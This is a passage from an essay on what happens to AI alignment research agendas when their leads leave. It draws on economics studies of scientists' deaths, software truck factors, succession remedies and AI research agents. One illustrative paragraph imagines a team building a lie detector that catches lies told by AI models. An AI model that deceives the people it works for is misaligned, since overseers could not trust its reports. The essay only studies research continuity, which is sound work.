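Unlike ARIA and ARC, the AI Objectives Institute had to manage without any help from its previous lead. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known for his work on privacy and internet security, had started it with Anders Sandberg of FHI. He died in San Francisco in September 2022 and had almost no time to brief a successor. FOSS Force (2022), citing Wikipedia, reports that doctors had diagnosed his cancer on 31 August and that he died of complications while they were preparing to treat it.

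Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, agreed to lead the institute after Eckersley's death, according to IAPP's (2023) summary of a Wired article. The article, *A privacy hero's final wish* (Greenberg, 2023), presented the institute as carrying out Eckersley's vision of directing AI towards human flourishing. It is sympathetic and appeared only about six months after he died, too early to show whether the research would last.

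From the start, *Peter Eckersley's homepage* described the institute as a new non-profit that would work on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". Under its later leadership, the institute set out its approach in a longer whitepaper. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the whitepaper came from Eckersley's own notes, so it may record his plans or mostly reflect his successors' interpretation of them.

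The AI Objectives Institute's later aims were broader. It wrote on its home page that it wanted AI, markets and bureaucracies to serve human interests, and that it built tools as well as doing research. It kept Eckersley's idea that an economy and an AI system can both pursue the wrong objective very efficiently, but its emphasis moved from transforming capitalism towards public participation and cooperation, with free markets among the means.

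Some of this change might have happened under Eckersley too, since the institute was still new when he died and new organizations often revise their aims. Its aims were also so general that Turan could have taken up many different projects and still been continuing Eckersley's work. It would be much easier to tell whether a successor had abandoned one of ARC's mathematical problems.

### What the successors had to work with

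| | Safeguarded AI | ARC | AI Objectives Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between old and new lead | They ran the programme together, and davidad stayed as adviser | Christiano collaborated on research from outside, then returned | None after Eckersley's death |
| Successor's earlier role | Technical specialist on the programme | Researcher, formerly at OpenAI | AI entrepreneur |
| What was written down | A detailed plan, funding calls and contracts | Papers and posts about the theory | A short statement of purpose, and later a whitepaper |
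| Secured funding | £59 million for a programme ending in late 2027 | Not known | Not known |

Ammann had every advantage in the table, so it is difficult to say which mattered most. In the first few months it was probably the money, because the outside teams had contracts and would have kept working under almost any competent director. Her judgement will matter more in deciding how to spend the money that ARIA had not yet committed in May 2026, and what to do if AI progress upsets the new plan as it did the old one.

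Hilton's case is better evidence that a successor can direct difficult theoretical research, since ARC chose a new goal and got results with it while Christiano had another job. Written work helped, but nobody took up MIRI's machine-learning agenda even though it, too, had a clear published paper. ARC also had people who already knew the theory and still thought its problems were worth solving.

The AI Objectives Institute managed after Eckersley's death with the least preparation of the three, perhaps because it had the least to hand over. A group that is only a year or two old loses reputation, contacts and a sense of direction when its founder dies, but it has few half-finished research projects that only the founder understood. A founder's death would probably do more damage to a programme like ARC's, where learning the background to a single problem can take months.

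None of the three successors had to overcome opposition from a host organisation. ARIA's managers had approved the change of course and backed Ammann's appointment, while ARC and the AI Objectives Institute were independent non-profits. John Schulman knew alignment research well when he took charge of it at OpenAI, but the company had already decided to split up the team he might have led.

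## What is measured when science and software projects lose a key person

Three handovers can't show what usually happens when a group loses its lead, because nobody knows how those groups would have done had the lead stayed. Economists have tried to address this problem by studying hundreds of eminent scientists and thousands of inventors alongside comparison groups. Software engineers have measured how much a project depends on each developer. None of this research is about alignment, and only some of it applies there.

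Economists who measure these losses mostly study deaths, because a resignation may itself be a result of failing work. A scientist's fatal heart attack at 57 is almost never related to how her experiments were going. If her colleagues then publish less than similar scientists who lost nobody, her absence is the likely reason. Sudden deaths are better evidence than expected ones, because a scientist who knows she is dying can choose her successors and hand over her projects.

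### Colleagues left behind

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang asked how much scientists lose when an eminent collaborator dies. Of the 10,349 elite life scientists on their list, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They excluded the 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 had written papers with 5,267 other faculty members at American medical schools.

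The economists matched nearly all of these coauthors with a coauthor of a star who was still alive. The two people in each pair had similar career ages, publication records and histories of working with their respective stars. The economists then counted everyone's papers each year, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

Suppose both groups average 20 weighted papers a year before the death. Some years later, the comparison group averages 18, because people publish less as they age, and the bereaved group averages 16.5. The bereaved group would have lost two of those 3.5 papers even without the death. The death accounts for the other 1.5, about 8% of 18.

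The real model estimates a coefficient β for the period after the death, and the change in output is

change = e^β − 1

In the 2009 revision of the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that collaborators' publication output fell by 8.2% after a star scientist died (β = −0.086, with the comparison group included). Some of that decline is unavoidable because the star can no longer write joint papers. When they counted only papers written without the star, output fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and they found no sign of recovery.

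Azoulay and colleagues also tried to work out what the coauthors had lost. If it was mainly the star's labor, those with a recent joint project should have suffered most, but they did only slightly worse than the others, and the difference could be chance. Working at the same institution made no clear difference, and neither did the star's connections to grant panels. But the model's coefficients imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose research overlapped most with the star's, against 6.5% for the rest. The researchers concluded that these scientists had lost a source of ideas.

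The 8% figure doesn't measure the effect of losing a research lead, because the average coauthor hadn't published with the star for nine years and many ran their own laboratories. The data also leave out the star's current students and junior researchers, who most resemble an alignment team's staff.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied something closer to working teams. They linked American tax records to patents and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, with 14,150 surviving co-inventors. They compared these with 13,350 co-inventors of people who had not died but matched the dead inventors in age and number of patent applications. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died were earning about $7,000 a year, or 4%, less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited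 them, were down 15%.

Most of the inventors who died were not stars. The loss was larger where the survivor and the dead inventor had worked together a lot. It was much smaller when Jaravel and colleagues left out their joint patents, so most of the damage was to work the two would have done together. The economists also checked colleagues at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor, and concluded that general disruption at the firm did not explain the result.

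The economists' explanation is that a partnership becomes more valuable with practice. Over several projects, two inventors learn how to divide a problem and interpret each other's half-formed ideas. An equally clever new partner has to learn this from the beginning. The tax records don't give causes of death, so some of the inventors who died may have been ill for years, but the results held when the economists excluded people who had ever claimed large medical expenses.

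Employers may be able to offset much of this loss. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly at 60 or younger, having worked full-time until shortly before. Their co-inventors went on to patent somewhat less than the colleagues of 845 similar inventors who had not died. But co-inventors who had the same employer as the deceased showed no decline, and they were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave the firm.

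This would be odd if losing a partner only did harm, because people at the same firm lost a partner too. Poege and colleagues argue that the firm needs somebody to finish the project, so the people who already know it can bargain for more resources or better conditions. The promotions came before any effect on patents, so they weren't simply rewards for inventing more. They were also more common when the dead inventor had held a senior post. Poege and colleagues infer the extra resources from this pattern, which is reasonable but depends on the firm wanting the work to continue.

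### Outsiders who move in

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a research subject when it loses a key person, which can't be learned by following that person's colleagues. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's view that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

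The economists needed a way to define small fields without relying on who knew whom. They used a program in PubMed, the main index of medical research, that finds articles similar to a given one by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, and they treated each set of similar articles as a subfield. For example, the program returns 72 related articles for a 1998 yeast paper from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. The economists compared 3,076 subfields around the last papers of 452 eminent scientists who had died with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by living ones. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

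After a star scientist's death, past collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The total rose by about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change.

An 8.6% rise in papers by non-collaborators can outweigh a 20.7% fall in papers by collaborators because collaborators originally wrote only about 11% of the papers. The fall lowers the total by about 2%, while the rise adds nearly 8%.

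Most of the newcomers were scientists who had done little or nothing in the subfield before, not the star's old rivals. They took up the subfield's central questions, but they cited more recent research and seldom built on the star's work. The increase was largest among papers that became very highly cited, while the number of little-cited papers fell slightly.

Few of the stars had held positions that would have let them keep these people out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the main American funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. The increase was concentrated around the most accomplished stars, and the economists suspect that outsiders had not wanted to compete with someone so good. Fewer newcomers arrived where the star's old collaborators controlled more of the funding or formed a tight group,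 but these differences are only correlations, and most are too uncertain to rely on.

Several details make these findings less encouraging. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they were writing these papers instead of others, and the subfields they neglected presumably lost something. The subfields that gained most were ones where the star's own work had been losing momentum. About half of the 452 stars had died after a long illness, which gave them time to arrange a succession, though the main results held when the economists looked at sudden deaths separately.

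### How engineers compute a truck factor

In 1994 somebody posted an invented news report on the mailing list for Python, then a young programming language, announcing the death of its creator, Guido van Rossum. The poster had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum, so the language was losing possible users even though he was well. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells the story as an early example of worry about what engineers now call the truck factor.

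Avelino and colleagues wanted to calculate truck factors automatically from the record of who changed which file. They first score each person's knowledge of each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not. D is the number of changes that person has made to it, and A is the number everyone else has made. Someone counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file.

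Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it five times, Ben has changed it ten times, and Chloe has changed it once. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Chloe 2.57, so Ana and Ben are its authors.

Now suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe belong to a team of five with ten files, and the scores give these authors:

| Developer | Files |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Chloe | 8, 9 |
| Dan | 1, 10 |
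| Eva | 9 |

The method repeatedly removes whoever is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files still have an author.

| People removed | Files that still have an author |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 of 10 |
| Ana | 7 of 10 |
| Ana and Ben | 4 of 10 |

This team has a truck factor of 2. If Ben and Dan had never worked on files 1, 5 and 6, the same five-person team would have had a truck factor of 1, because removing Ana alone would have left four files covered.

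Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The truck factor was 1 in 45 projects (34%) and 2 in another 42 (31%), so about two thirds of the projects depended on one or two people. The highest value was 57, for the Linux kernel.

The truck factor can change greatly depending on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing other software, has a truck factor of 250 if its thousands of installation recipes are included, because many people contribute one, and 2 if they are left out. The cut-off at half the files is also an assumption, and the method gives forgotten and essential files equal weight.

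The researchers then asked the developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the method had named. Developers agreed for 24 of the 62 projects with usable answers, partly agreed for six, disagreed for 27 and gave no clear answer for five. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over. Some developers pointed out that the person named had already moved on. The method can name such people because it gives a lot of credit to whoever first wrote a file.

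A project with a low truck factor is vulnerable to departures, but many such projects never lose anyone. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) therefore treats the departure of everyone in a project's truck factor as a separate event, and measures how often it happens and how often projects survive it. Avelino and colleagues' survey happened to include three projects whose only truck-factor developer had already left.

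Some problems in Metrics, a tool for monitoring software, went unresolved for a long time until another developer offered to maintain it. The developers of homebrew-cask, an extension of Homebrew, said they were not in trouble, and credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. PocketHub, an Android app for GitHub, had become almost inactive. But its main author worked for GitHub, which had stopped maintaining the app, so the project lost the company's support as well as its author. Three projects are far too few to estimate a survival rate, but they show that outcomes can differ widely after a project loses a key developer.

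When asked what would soften such a loss, developers most often mentioned documentation (36 answers), followed by an active community (15), and automatic tests and readable code (10 each). These answers show what experienced people believe helps, but the survey did not measure whether it does.

Many people who leave software projects come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper on whether losing core developers is as critical as people assume, describes an earlier study of 18 open-source projects. Every core developer had taken at least one break, and 45% had stopped contributing completely for a year or more. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. A researcher who takes a government job for two years is probably more like a volunteer who has stopped writing code for a while than like a scientist who has died.

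### What could carry over to alignment research

One of the two studies of dead scientists tracks the people left behind and reports a permanent loss, while the other tracks research topics and reports a renewal. These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. The first is more relevant to an organization that has lost its lead, because the organization employs the people left behind. The second is more relevant to a funder who wants a question answered and doesn't mind who answers it.

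But newcomers may not continue the agenda they find. In the life sciences, they kept the questions but brought their own ideas about how to answer them. Roughly the same happened with debate after its authors left OpenAI. The 2019 results also fit Christiano's worry about crowding other people out.

Whether newcomers enter a vacated subfield depends on who works in related fields. American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, many of them in neighbouring specialities and able to move into a vacated subfield with fairly little retraining. Some alignment research, such as weak-to-strong generalization, also has researchers in related fields who could make such a move. The learning-theoretic agenda, which requires much unusual mathematics, has hardly any. If one of its few researchers died or quit, it would be unwise to count on an outsider taking up the work.

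Azoulay and colleagues also warn that their 2019 findings may not apply to fields with very small research teams, such as pure mathematics, though it is hard to say how the results would differ. They suggest that people who work alone or nearly alone may find it easier to enter a vacated field. They expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. The closest example in their data was large clinical trials, where the results looked similar but the sample was too small to be sure. For alignment research on the most capable models, the expensive equipment is computing power, and a few companies decide who gets it.

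Most alignment leads who leave are still alive and working. Former colleagues can consult them, unless they have gone to a competitor and confidentiality forbids it. Poege and colleagues excluded job moves from their definition of a lost collaborator partly for this reason, since earlier research had found that a good deal of knowledge passes between former collaborators at different firms. A resignation should therefore harm the field less than a death, but it also leaves less room for newcomers. If outsiders stay away from a subject because a very good researcher is working on it, they have the same reason to stay away after she moves from OpenAI to Anthropic.

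But a resignation can be worse for the team the lead leaves behind. The German firms that lost an inventor had wanted to keep him, and had good reason to promote his colleagues and finish his projects. When a lead resigns because the company has stopped backing the work, as Leike seems to have done, nobody is trying to fill the gap.

Leads can also take colleagues with them. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt, which breaks up teams without any member dying. Inventors who depended on their teams went on to produce fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who had worked together were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Some of that gain may be selection, since teams that work well have more reason to stay together. Even so, this finding and Jaravel and colleagues' result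 about practice suggest that Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun did well to leave Apollo for Goodfire as a group, and that Apollo lost their experience of working together as well as their individual skills.

The truck factor is harder to apply to research agendas. Someone could compute it by counting papers instead of files, and for an agenda with a single author the result would be correct but obvious. For a team it could be badly misleading, because a list of authors doesn't show who can get computing power, and Superalignment may have depended on Sutskever for that. A developer who replied to Avelino and colleagues similarly objected that the real loss to a project is its institutional memory, which no automatic system can account for unless all of the project's communication is public.

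The economists' results also suggest waiting longer before judging a case. The fall in the life scientists' output became clear only after three or four years, and Jaravel and colleagues found the inventors' losses still growing after more than four. They think the delay is partly because projects already under way keep producing results for a time, as Superalignment's did. Most of the alignment leads who have left the big companies did so after 2020, and some much more recently, so a steady flow of papers in the first year or two after a departure is weak evidence that the agenda is unharmed.

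## Succession, documentation and team structure

Nobody has run an experiment comparing research groups that prepare to lose their lead with similar groups that don't, so the case for any remedy rests on what happened in a few groups and on rough arithmetic. Most remedies use up the lead's own time. This is a serious drawback because few people can do her job, which is why the agenda is fragile in the first place.

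### A deputy who makes real decisions

A deputy can preserve some of a lead's judgement, but only if she has practised making decisions that might turn out badly. The lead could give her control of a fifth of the team's budget, so that she can start or drop projects within it without asking. She could also run the whole group for a month each year while the lead is away. The lead and deputy would then find out whether managers and funders will deal with her.

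A deputy also needs formal recognition. If Oxford had agreed in writing who would act for Bostrom in his absence, years before it suspended him, it would have found it harder to refuse to discuss FHI's future with his staff.

A lead who spends half a day a week going over her deputy's decisions gives up a tenth of her time. She also has to accept some projects she would not have chosen. That is a lot to ask of a group of five, and it helps explain why small labs mostly hire people to carry out the founder's ideas.

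The deputy may also leave when the lead does, as happened at Apollo. An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose a lead has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and nobody replaces anyone who leaves. The chance that she is still there after three years is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so a sole lead is gone within three years with probability 49%. If there are two leads and their reasons for leaving are unrelated, the chance that both are gone is

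0.488 × 0.488 = 0.238

or 24%. But two leads of the same team usually have the same managers and the same funder. Suppose that half of the risk comes from a common cause, such as a dispute with management, which has a 10% chance of happening each year and drives out both. To keep each lead's total risk at 20% a year, each must also have a one-in-nine chance of leaving for her own reasons in a year without a dispute, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Over three years:

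chance of a dispute = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

chance that a given lead leaves for her own reasons, if there is no dispute = 1 − (8/9)³ = 0.298

chance that both are gone = 0.271 + 0.729 × 0.298² = 0.336

or 34%. The second lead takes 25 percentage points off the risk if the two are independent, but only 15 if they share half of it.

Recruiting quickly doesn't help much with the risk that leads share. If the group fills any vacancy at the end of each year, the agenda is without a lead only when both leave in the same year. The chance of that is 4% a year if their departures are independent and about 11% if they share half their risk.

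| Illustration | Chance of having no lead at some point in three years, with no replacements | The same, with vacancies filled at the end of each year |
|---|---|---|
| One lead | 49% | 49% |
| Two independent leads | 24% | 12% |
| Two leads who share half their risk | 34% | 30% |

A group can reduce the risk that both leads leave over the same dispute by choosing a second lead who has her own relationship with management. Leike seems to have lacked such a relationship at OpenAI. For the agenda as a whole, a second group at another institution is better, because a dispute at one institution doesn't affect the other. Debate research now has groups at several institutions.

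Some common causes are good reasons to stop, however, as Soares and Yudkowsky's loss of confidence in MIRI's private programme may have been.

### Overlap and fixed terms

Overlap between leads lets the old one pass on contacts and half-finished arguments that nobody has written down. When Nora Ammann left PIBBSS for ARIA, both of her successors already worked there. She wrote in her announcement, *New Executive Team & Board*, that Dusan Nesic had led operations for about two years, Lucas Teixeira had joined just over eight months earlier, and the team had been preparing for the change for a while.

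A three-month overlap between the old lead and the new one takes a quarter of a lead-year. That is little compared with the months a successor might otherwise need to learn the background. But a team needs notice to arrange an overlap, and Eckersley's colleagues had almost none. Even a planned overlap can fail if the old lead stays on as an adviser and everybody keeps going to him for decisions.

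Fixed terms give an organization the notice it needs to recruit successors early. ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for directors who would start in May 2027, about nine months later. FHI's staff never had a deadline for choosing Bostrom's successor.

The main drawback of fixed terms is the time each new lead spends learning. If that takes six months, it uses up a sixth of a three-year term or a tenth of a five-year term. For a mathematical agenda like ARC's, three years is probably too short. A term can also end just as the results start to arrive.

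Fixed terms are a good way to keep a programme and its funding going, but they may not preserve the first director's agenda, because new leads bring their own ideas.

### Reasons, failures and code

Research papers mostly describe what worked, but a successor also needs to know what failed, why the lead thought it failed, and what would have changed the lead's mind.

Suppose a team is building a lie detector for AI models. It drops a method that caught 90% of the lies told by the first model tested but only 55% of those told by the second. The lead spends ten minutes writing down these figures and noting that she blames the narrow set of training questions and would try again with a broader set. Two years later, her successor can see that the method failed and judge whether her explanation still holds.

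A log of such decisions would also make departures easier to interpret, because it would show whether the work had already slowed and whether the lead was getting the staff and computing time she asked for.

Jessica Taylor explained in an essay why she stopped working on MIRI's machine-learning agenda. Soares, by contrast, could not say why MIRI's private programme had failed. A detailed log might not have settled the question, but it would have given someone else a chance to try.

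How much time is such a record worth? If a lead spends 10% of her time on documentation for three years, the cost is

0.1 × 3 = 0.3 lead-years

On the earlier assumption, there is a 49% chance that she leaves in that time and somebody needs the record. To break even, it must save a successor

0.3 ÷ 0.488 = 0.61 years

or about seven months. This assumes that the successor's time is worth as much as the lead's and that there will be a successor. If the chance of finding one is only half, the record has to save her about 15 months.

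Saving a successor seven months is plausible for an agenda with a long history of dead ends, since a newcomer could easily spend two or three months on each. It is much less plausible for weak-to-strong generalization, which outsiders took up from a paper and some code. A shorter log is more likely to be worth the time. If it takes the lead an hour a week, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week, it makes up for that time by saving a successor a little under two months. This estimate also leaves out any benefit while the lead is still there, such as new recruits reading the log instead of asking her.

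Records don't help when nobody wants to use them, as happened with Taylor's at MIRI. Secrecy is another obstacle, though a group worried about publishing dangerous ideas could give two or three trusted outsiders the right to read everything if the programme stops.

Public code lets researchers repeat an experiment and change one thing about it after the lead leaves. A team that plans from the start to publish its code may need only a few days per paper to tidy it up, and junior staff can do most of that work. But somebody has to keep the code working as other software changes, and outsiders may not have the models or chips to run it. Code also rarely records why the researchers chose one experiment over another, so it does not replace the log.

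### Computing power in countable units

Leike's team never learned how much computing power OpenAI's 20% pledge entitled it to in any particular year. A clearer promise would give an amount, a type of chip and a date. For example, a company could promise a team 1,000 chips of a stated type, running day and night, every quarter. That is about 2.2 million chip-hours a quarter, and the team would know within a week whether it was getting the chips.

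The promise of hours partly replaces the lead's internal standing. A successor who knows none of the senior managers could still cite it when asking for the hours. Negotiating it takes the lead perhaps a few days a year, but she may save as much time by not having to plead for extra capacity between budget reviews.

OpenAI can measure its use of computing power in this much detail. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how the company's allocation of chips changed in August 2026, after it restricted work on its Astra model. In one week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

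The same figures suggest that the promise could fail. If researchers find other uses for spare chips within a week, a team that uses little computing power while waiting for a new lead may struggle to get its share back. The promise should therefore let the team save unused computing hours for later.

A bigger weakness is that the company can dissolve the team. A promise made to the Superalignment team by name would have lapsed when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. A promise tied to a research problem would last longer, but managers could redefine the problem, as Altman did with the 20% pledge. To guard against both, the promise could give the hours to the team and, if the team breaks up, to whoever continues a listed set of projects. Managers could still drop the research, but they would have to say so.

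### Limits on workload

Most of these measures reduce the damage when a lead leaves, but limiting her workload can make her less likely to leave. If that cuts her yearly chance of leaving from 20% to 15%, the chance that she leaves within three years falls from 49% to 39%. Adding a second lead helps more, even if the two share half the risk of leaving, but it requires the group to find another person who can lead.

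Distill could have calculated how many articles each editor had time for and refused the rest. An unpaid editor with five spare hours a week has about 250 hours a year, enough for five articles that each need 50 hours of help. The journal would have published less and disappointed some authors, but they might have preferred a quick refusal to a slow, indecisive review.

A group can also move work away from the lead, as ARC plans to do by hiring a chief of staff. The group has to pay a salary and spend some time on training, but this frees up the lead's time, which is the hardest to replace.

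Limits on working hours fail when the lead ignores them, and people who believe that AI may soon threaten everyone's lives find it hard to stop work on time. Limits also don't resolve disputes about priorities and computing power, which were Leike's complaints.

### Funders' conditions

Funders can require some of this preparation, and in other fields they do. Under *8.1.2 Prior Approval Requirements*, an institution with a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must get permission if a researcher named in the award withdraws from the project, is absent for three months in a row, or cuts her time on it by a quarter or more. Successive cuts are added together, so a full-time lead can take an outside job for one day a week without permission, but adding a second day would require it. If NIH doesn't accept the proposed replacement, it can suspend or end the grant.

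If one of FHI's large funders had applied such a rule in 2023, Oxford would probably have had to propose an acting lead while Bostrom was suspended.

NIH also lets a lead take the rest of her grant, and often the equipment, to a new employer if the old one agrees to give up the grant. She can avoid a new peer review if her aims stay much the same and the new employer has suitable facilities. This makes it easier for an agenda to move, as parameter decomposition did, but the colleagues who stay behind lose the money as well as the lead.

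Investors in private funds are stricter about the loss of a key person. ILPA, an association of these investors, recommends that a fund automatically stop making new investments when a key person leaves, and that the stop become permanent within 180 days unless a large majority of the investors vote to resume. In private equity funds, these suspensions last about 170 days on average, according to Preqin's *Remedial actions following key person events in investment funds*.

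A research funder shouldn't copy this directly, because if a group of five can't start new projects for half a year, its best junior researchers will look for other jobs. In a milder version, the funder would keep paying salaries while it considers the replacement. Better still, it could approve a deputy when it makes the grant. JD Supra's *How Do Fund Sponsors Resolve a Key Person Event?* mentions a similar arrangement in a few investment funds, where the manager can appoint a replacement whom the investors have already accepted.

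ILPA also wants funds to list the people who will determine the results, whatever their titles. This is good advice for research too. A list of the people who ran Superalignment's experiments day to day might have left out Sutskever, although he may have been the only person who could get the team its computing power.

The British government funds alignment research through the Alignment Project. Its standard contract, DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, makes the recipient's research lead the official representative for the project. It also requires the recipient to report immediately anything that threatens to interfere with the work, which would surely include the lead's resignation. The department reviews each grant every month, so it should learn of problems early.

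A funder who learns that a lead has resigned has to judge the proposed successor, and few people in AI safety can do that well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the AI teams at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that a shortage of advisers is delaying most of the money philanthropists want to spend on the field. A recruiter has reason to stress this shortage, but it is another argument for approving deputies in advance, when the funder is already reading the proposal and the lead would only have to add a page.

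Such conditions can also make dependence worse. If a grant is tied to a named person, she can threaten to take it with her, and her colleagues have less reason to build up anyone else.

### Closing when the lead leaves

It may be more efficient to build a group around one person and close it when she leaves. On the illustrative figures used here, a lead stays about five years on average. If she spends a tenth of her time on a deputy and another tenth on documentation, she gives up a year of research to prepare for a successor who may want to work on something else.

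Directors at the Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes mainly in Germany, lead independent departments with complete scientific freedom and stable, long-term funding. According to the Society's *Director at Max Planck*, when a director retires, the Society closes the department and then generally reopens it for a new director, who builds it around a different research programme.

This practice has advantages. A director can hire people who suit her ideas without asking whether any of them could replace her. When she retires, the Society can look for the best scientist available, rather than the best one willing to continue her plan. It doesn't have to decide whether the old programme is still worth continuing, which its own staff could hardly judge impartially. The finding that newcomers often do well in a field after an eminent scientist dies also gives the practice some support.

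A department can close gradually after its leader leaves. Jürgen Renn led a department on the history of knowledge from 1994 to 2023. The Max Planck Society appointed him founding director of another institute in June 2022, but his old department stayed open until 31 December 2024, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Closure of the Department "Structural Changes in Systems of Knowledge"*. This gave his staff time to finish projects and look for other work.

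The earlier closure of an institute in Starnberg, near Munich, went less smoothly. The Society founded it in 1970 to study life in a scientific and technical world. Leendertz explains in *Die Politik der Entpolitisierung* that it was built around the research interests of the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas joined him as second director in 1971, but an attempt to appoint a third failed in 1976.

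After Weizsäcker retired, attempts to stabilize the institute through new appointments also failed. According to the Max Planck Society's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas resigned in April 1981, and the Society's senate voted in May to close the institute. Having a second director did not keep the institute open, but its dependence on Weizsäcker was probably not the only reason it closed, since it had been controversial from the start.

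The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science considers many of the problems the Starnberg institute studied surprisingly topical today, including the social responsibility of science and questions now discussed under the heading of the Anthropocene. An institution that closes a group when its lead leaves risks dropping a subject decades before others see its value.

Retirements also give managers a convenient moment to cut work for other reasons. In October 1996 the Max Planck Society's new president announced that he would close its history institute in Göttingen when its two directors retired. The American Historical Association (1997) reported that he blamed a shrinking budget and that his opponents disputed this. The institute stayed open, but in 2006 the Society's senate closed the institute's medieval and modern departments and, as the Society announced, gave it a new name and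 a new subject, social integration in culturally diverse societies.

The Society can follow this practice because it usually knows when a director will retire and has the money to start again with someone else. Alignment leads tend to leave in mid-career and at short notice, and most of their organizations don't have the money to start again. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years also can't wait, as the Society can, for a forgotten question to come back into fashion.

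An agenda that needs to last only a few years may still need a succession plan, because a shorter horizon reduces the time spent preparing as well as the benefit. Over a single year, documentation takes a tenth of the lead's time and the chance of a departure is 20%, so the record has to save a successor six months to be worthwhile, which is not much less than before. The case for going without a plan is stronger if the deadline is so close that the successor couldn't use the time she saved.

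Closing a group makes most sense when its work is exploratory theory that depends on one person's taste and is already public. It makes much less sense when other people rely on the work every month, as they do with tests of new models for dangerous abilities. A lead who expects to close her group can also write most of the documentation in her last six months, which takes far less work than keeping careful records for three years. This plan depends on her getting those six months.

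### What AI research agents change

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the technical work at the big AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own.

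People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Even among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, more than half required people to step in at least once. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to a lead's job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was given six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments, and wrote a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed them.

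The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were much like the original authors'. They abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, based on small tests that couldn't settle the matter. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

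A new lead who inherits a question and a budget but no advice from her predecessor is in a similar position. She needs to know how much evidence it takes to give up a good idea, and the agents were bad at judging this. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models.

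Agents like these make a group less dependent on its engineers. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers can now get some of those teams' knowledge from an agent at any time, even if the people who had it leave.

AI agents may make the group more dependent on its lead. Suppose a project takes ten working days, including one for the lead's decisions. If agents reduce the other nine days to one, her decisions take up half of the project instead of a tenth. She can also direct more projects at once, so more work stops when she leaves. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may matter more too. If computing power does matter more, so would a lead's standing inside the company.

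Many junior researchers learn to judge experiments by running them, so they may get less practice judging them when agents run the experiments instead. A group could make up for this by having its deputy decide what the agents do next and comparing her choices with the lead's every few weeks.

Agents should greatly reduce the time it takes to keep records. The agents in the experiment could keep a running research log, and they wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. If agents cut the time a lead spends on documentation from 10% to 2%, the record would only have to save a successor about six weeks to be worth keeping. But one reviewer found that an agent's dense and heavily hedged writing often obscured what it had done, so somebody would still have to edit the log. An agent also can't record why the lead distrusted a result unless she has told it.

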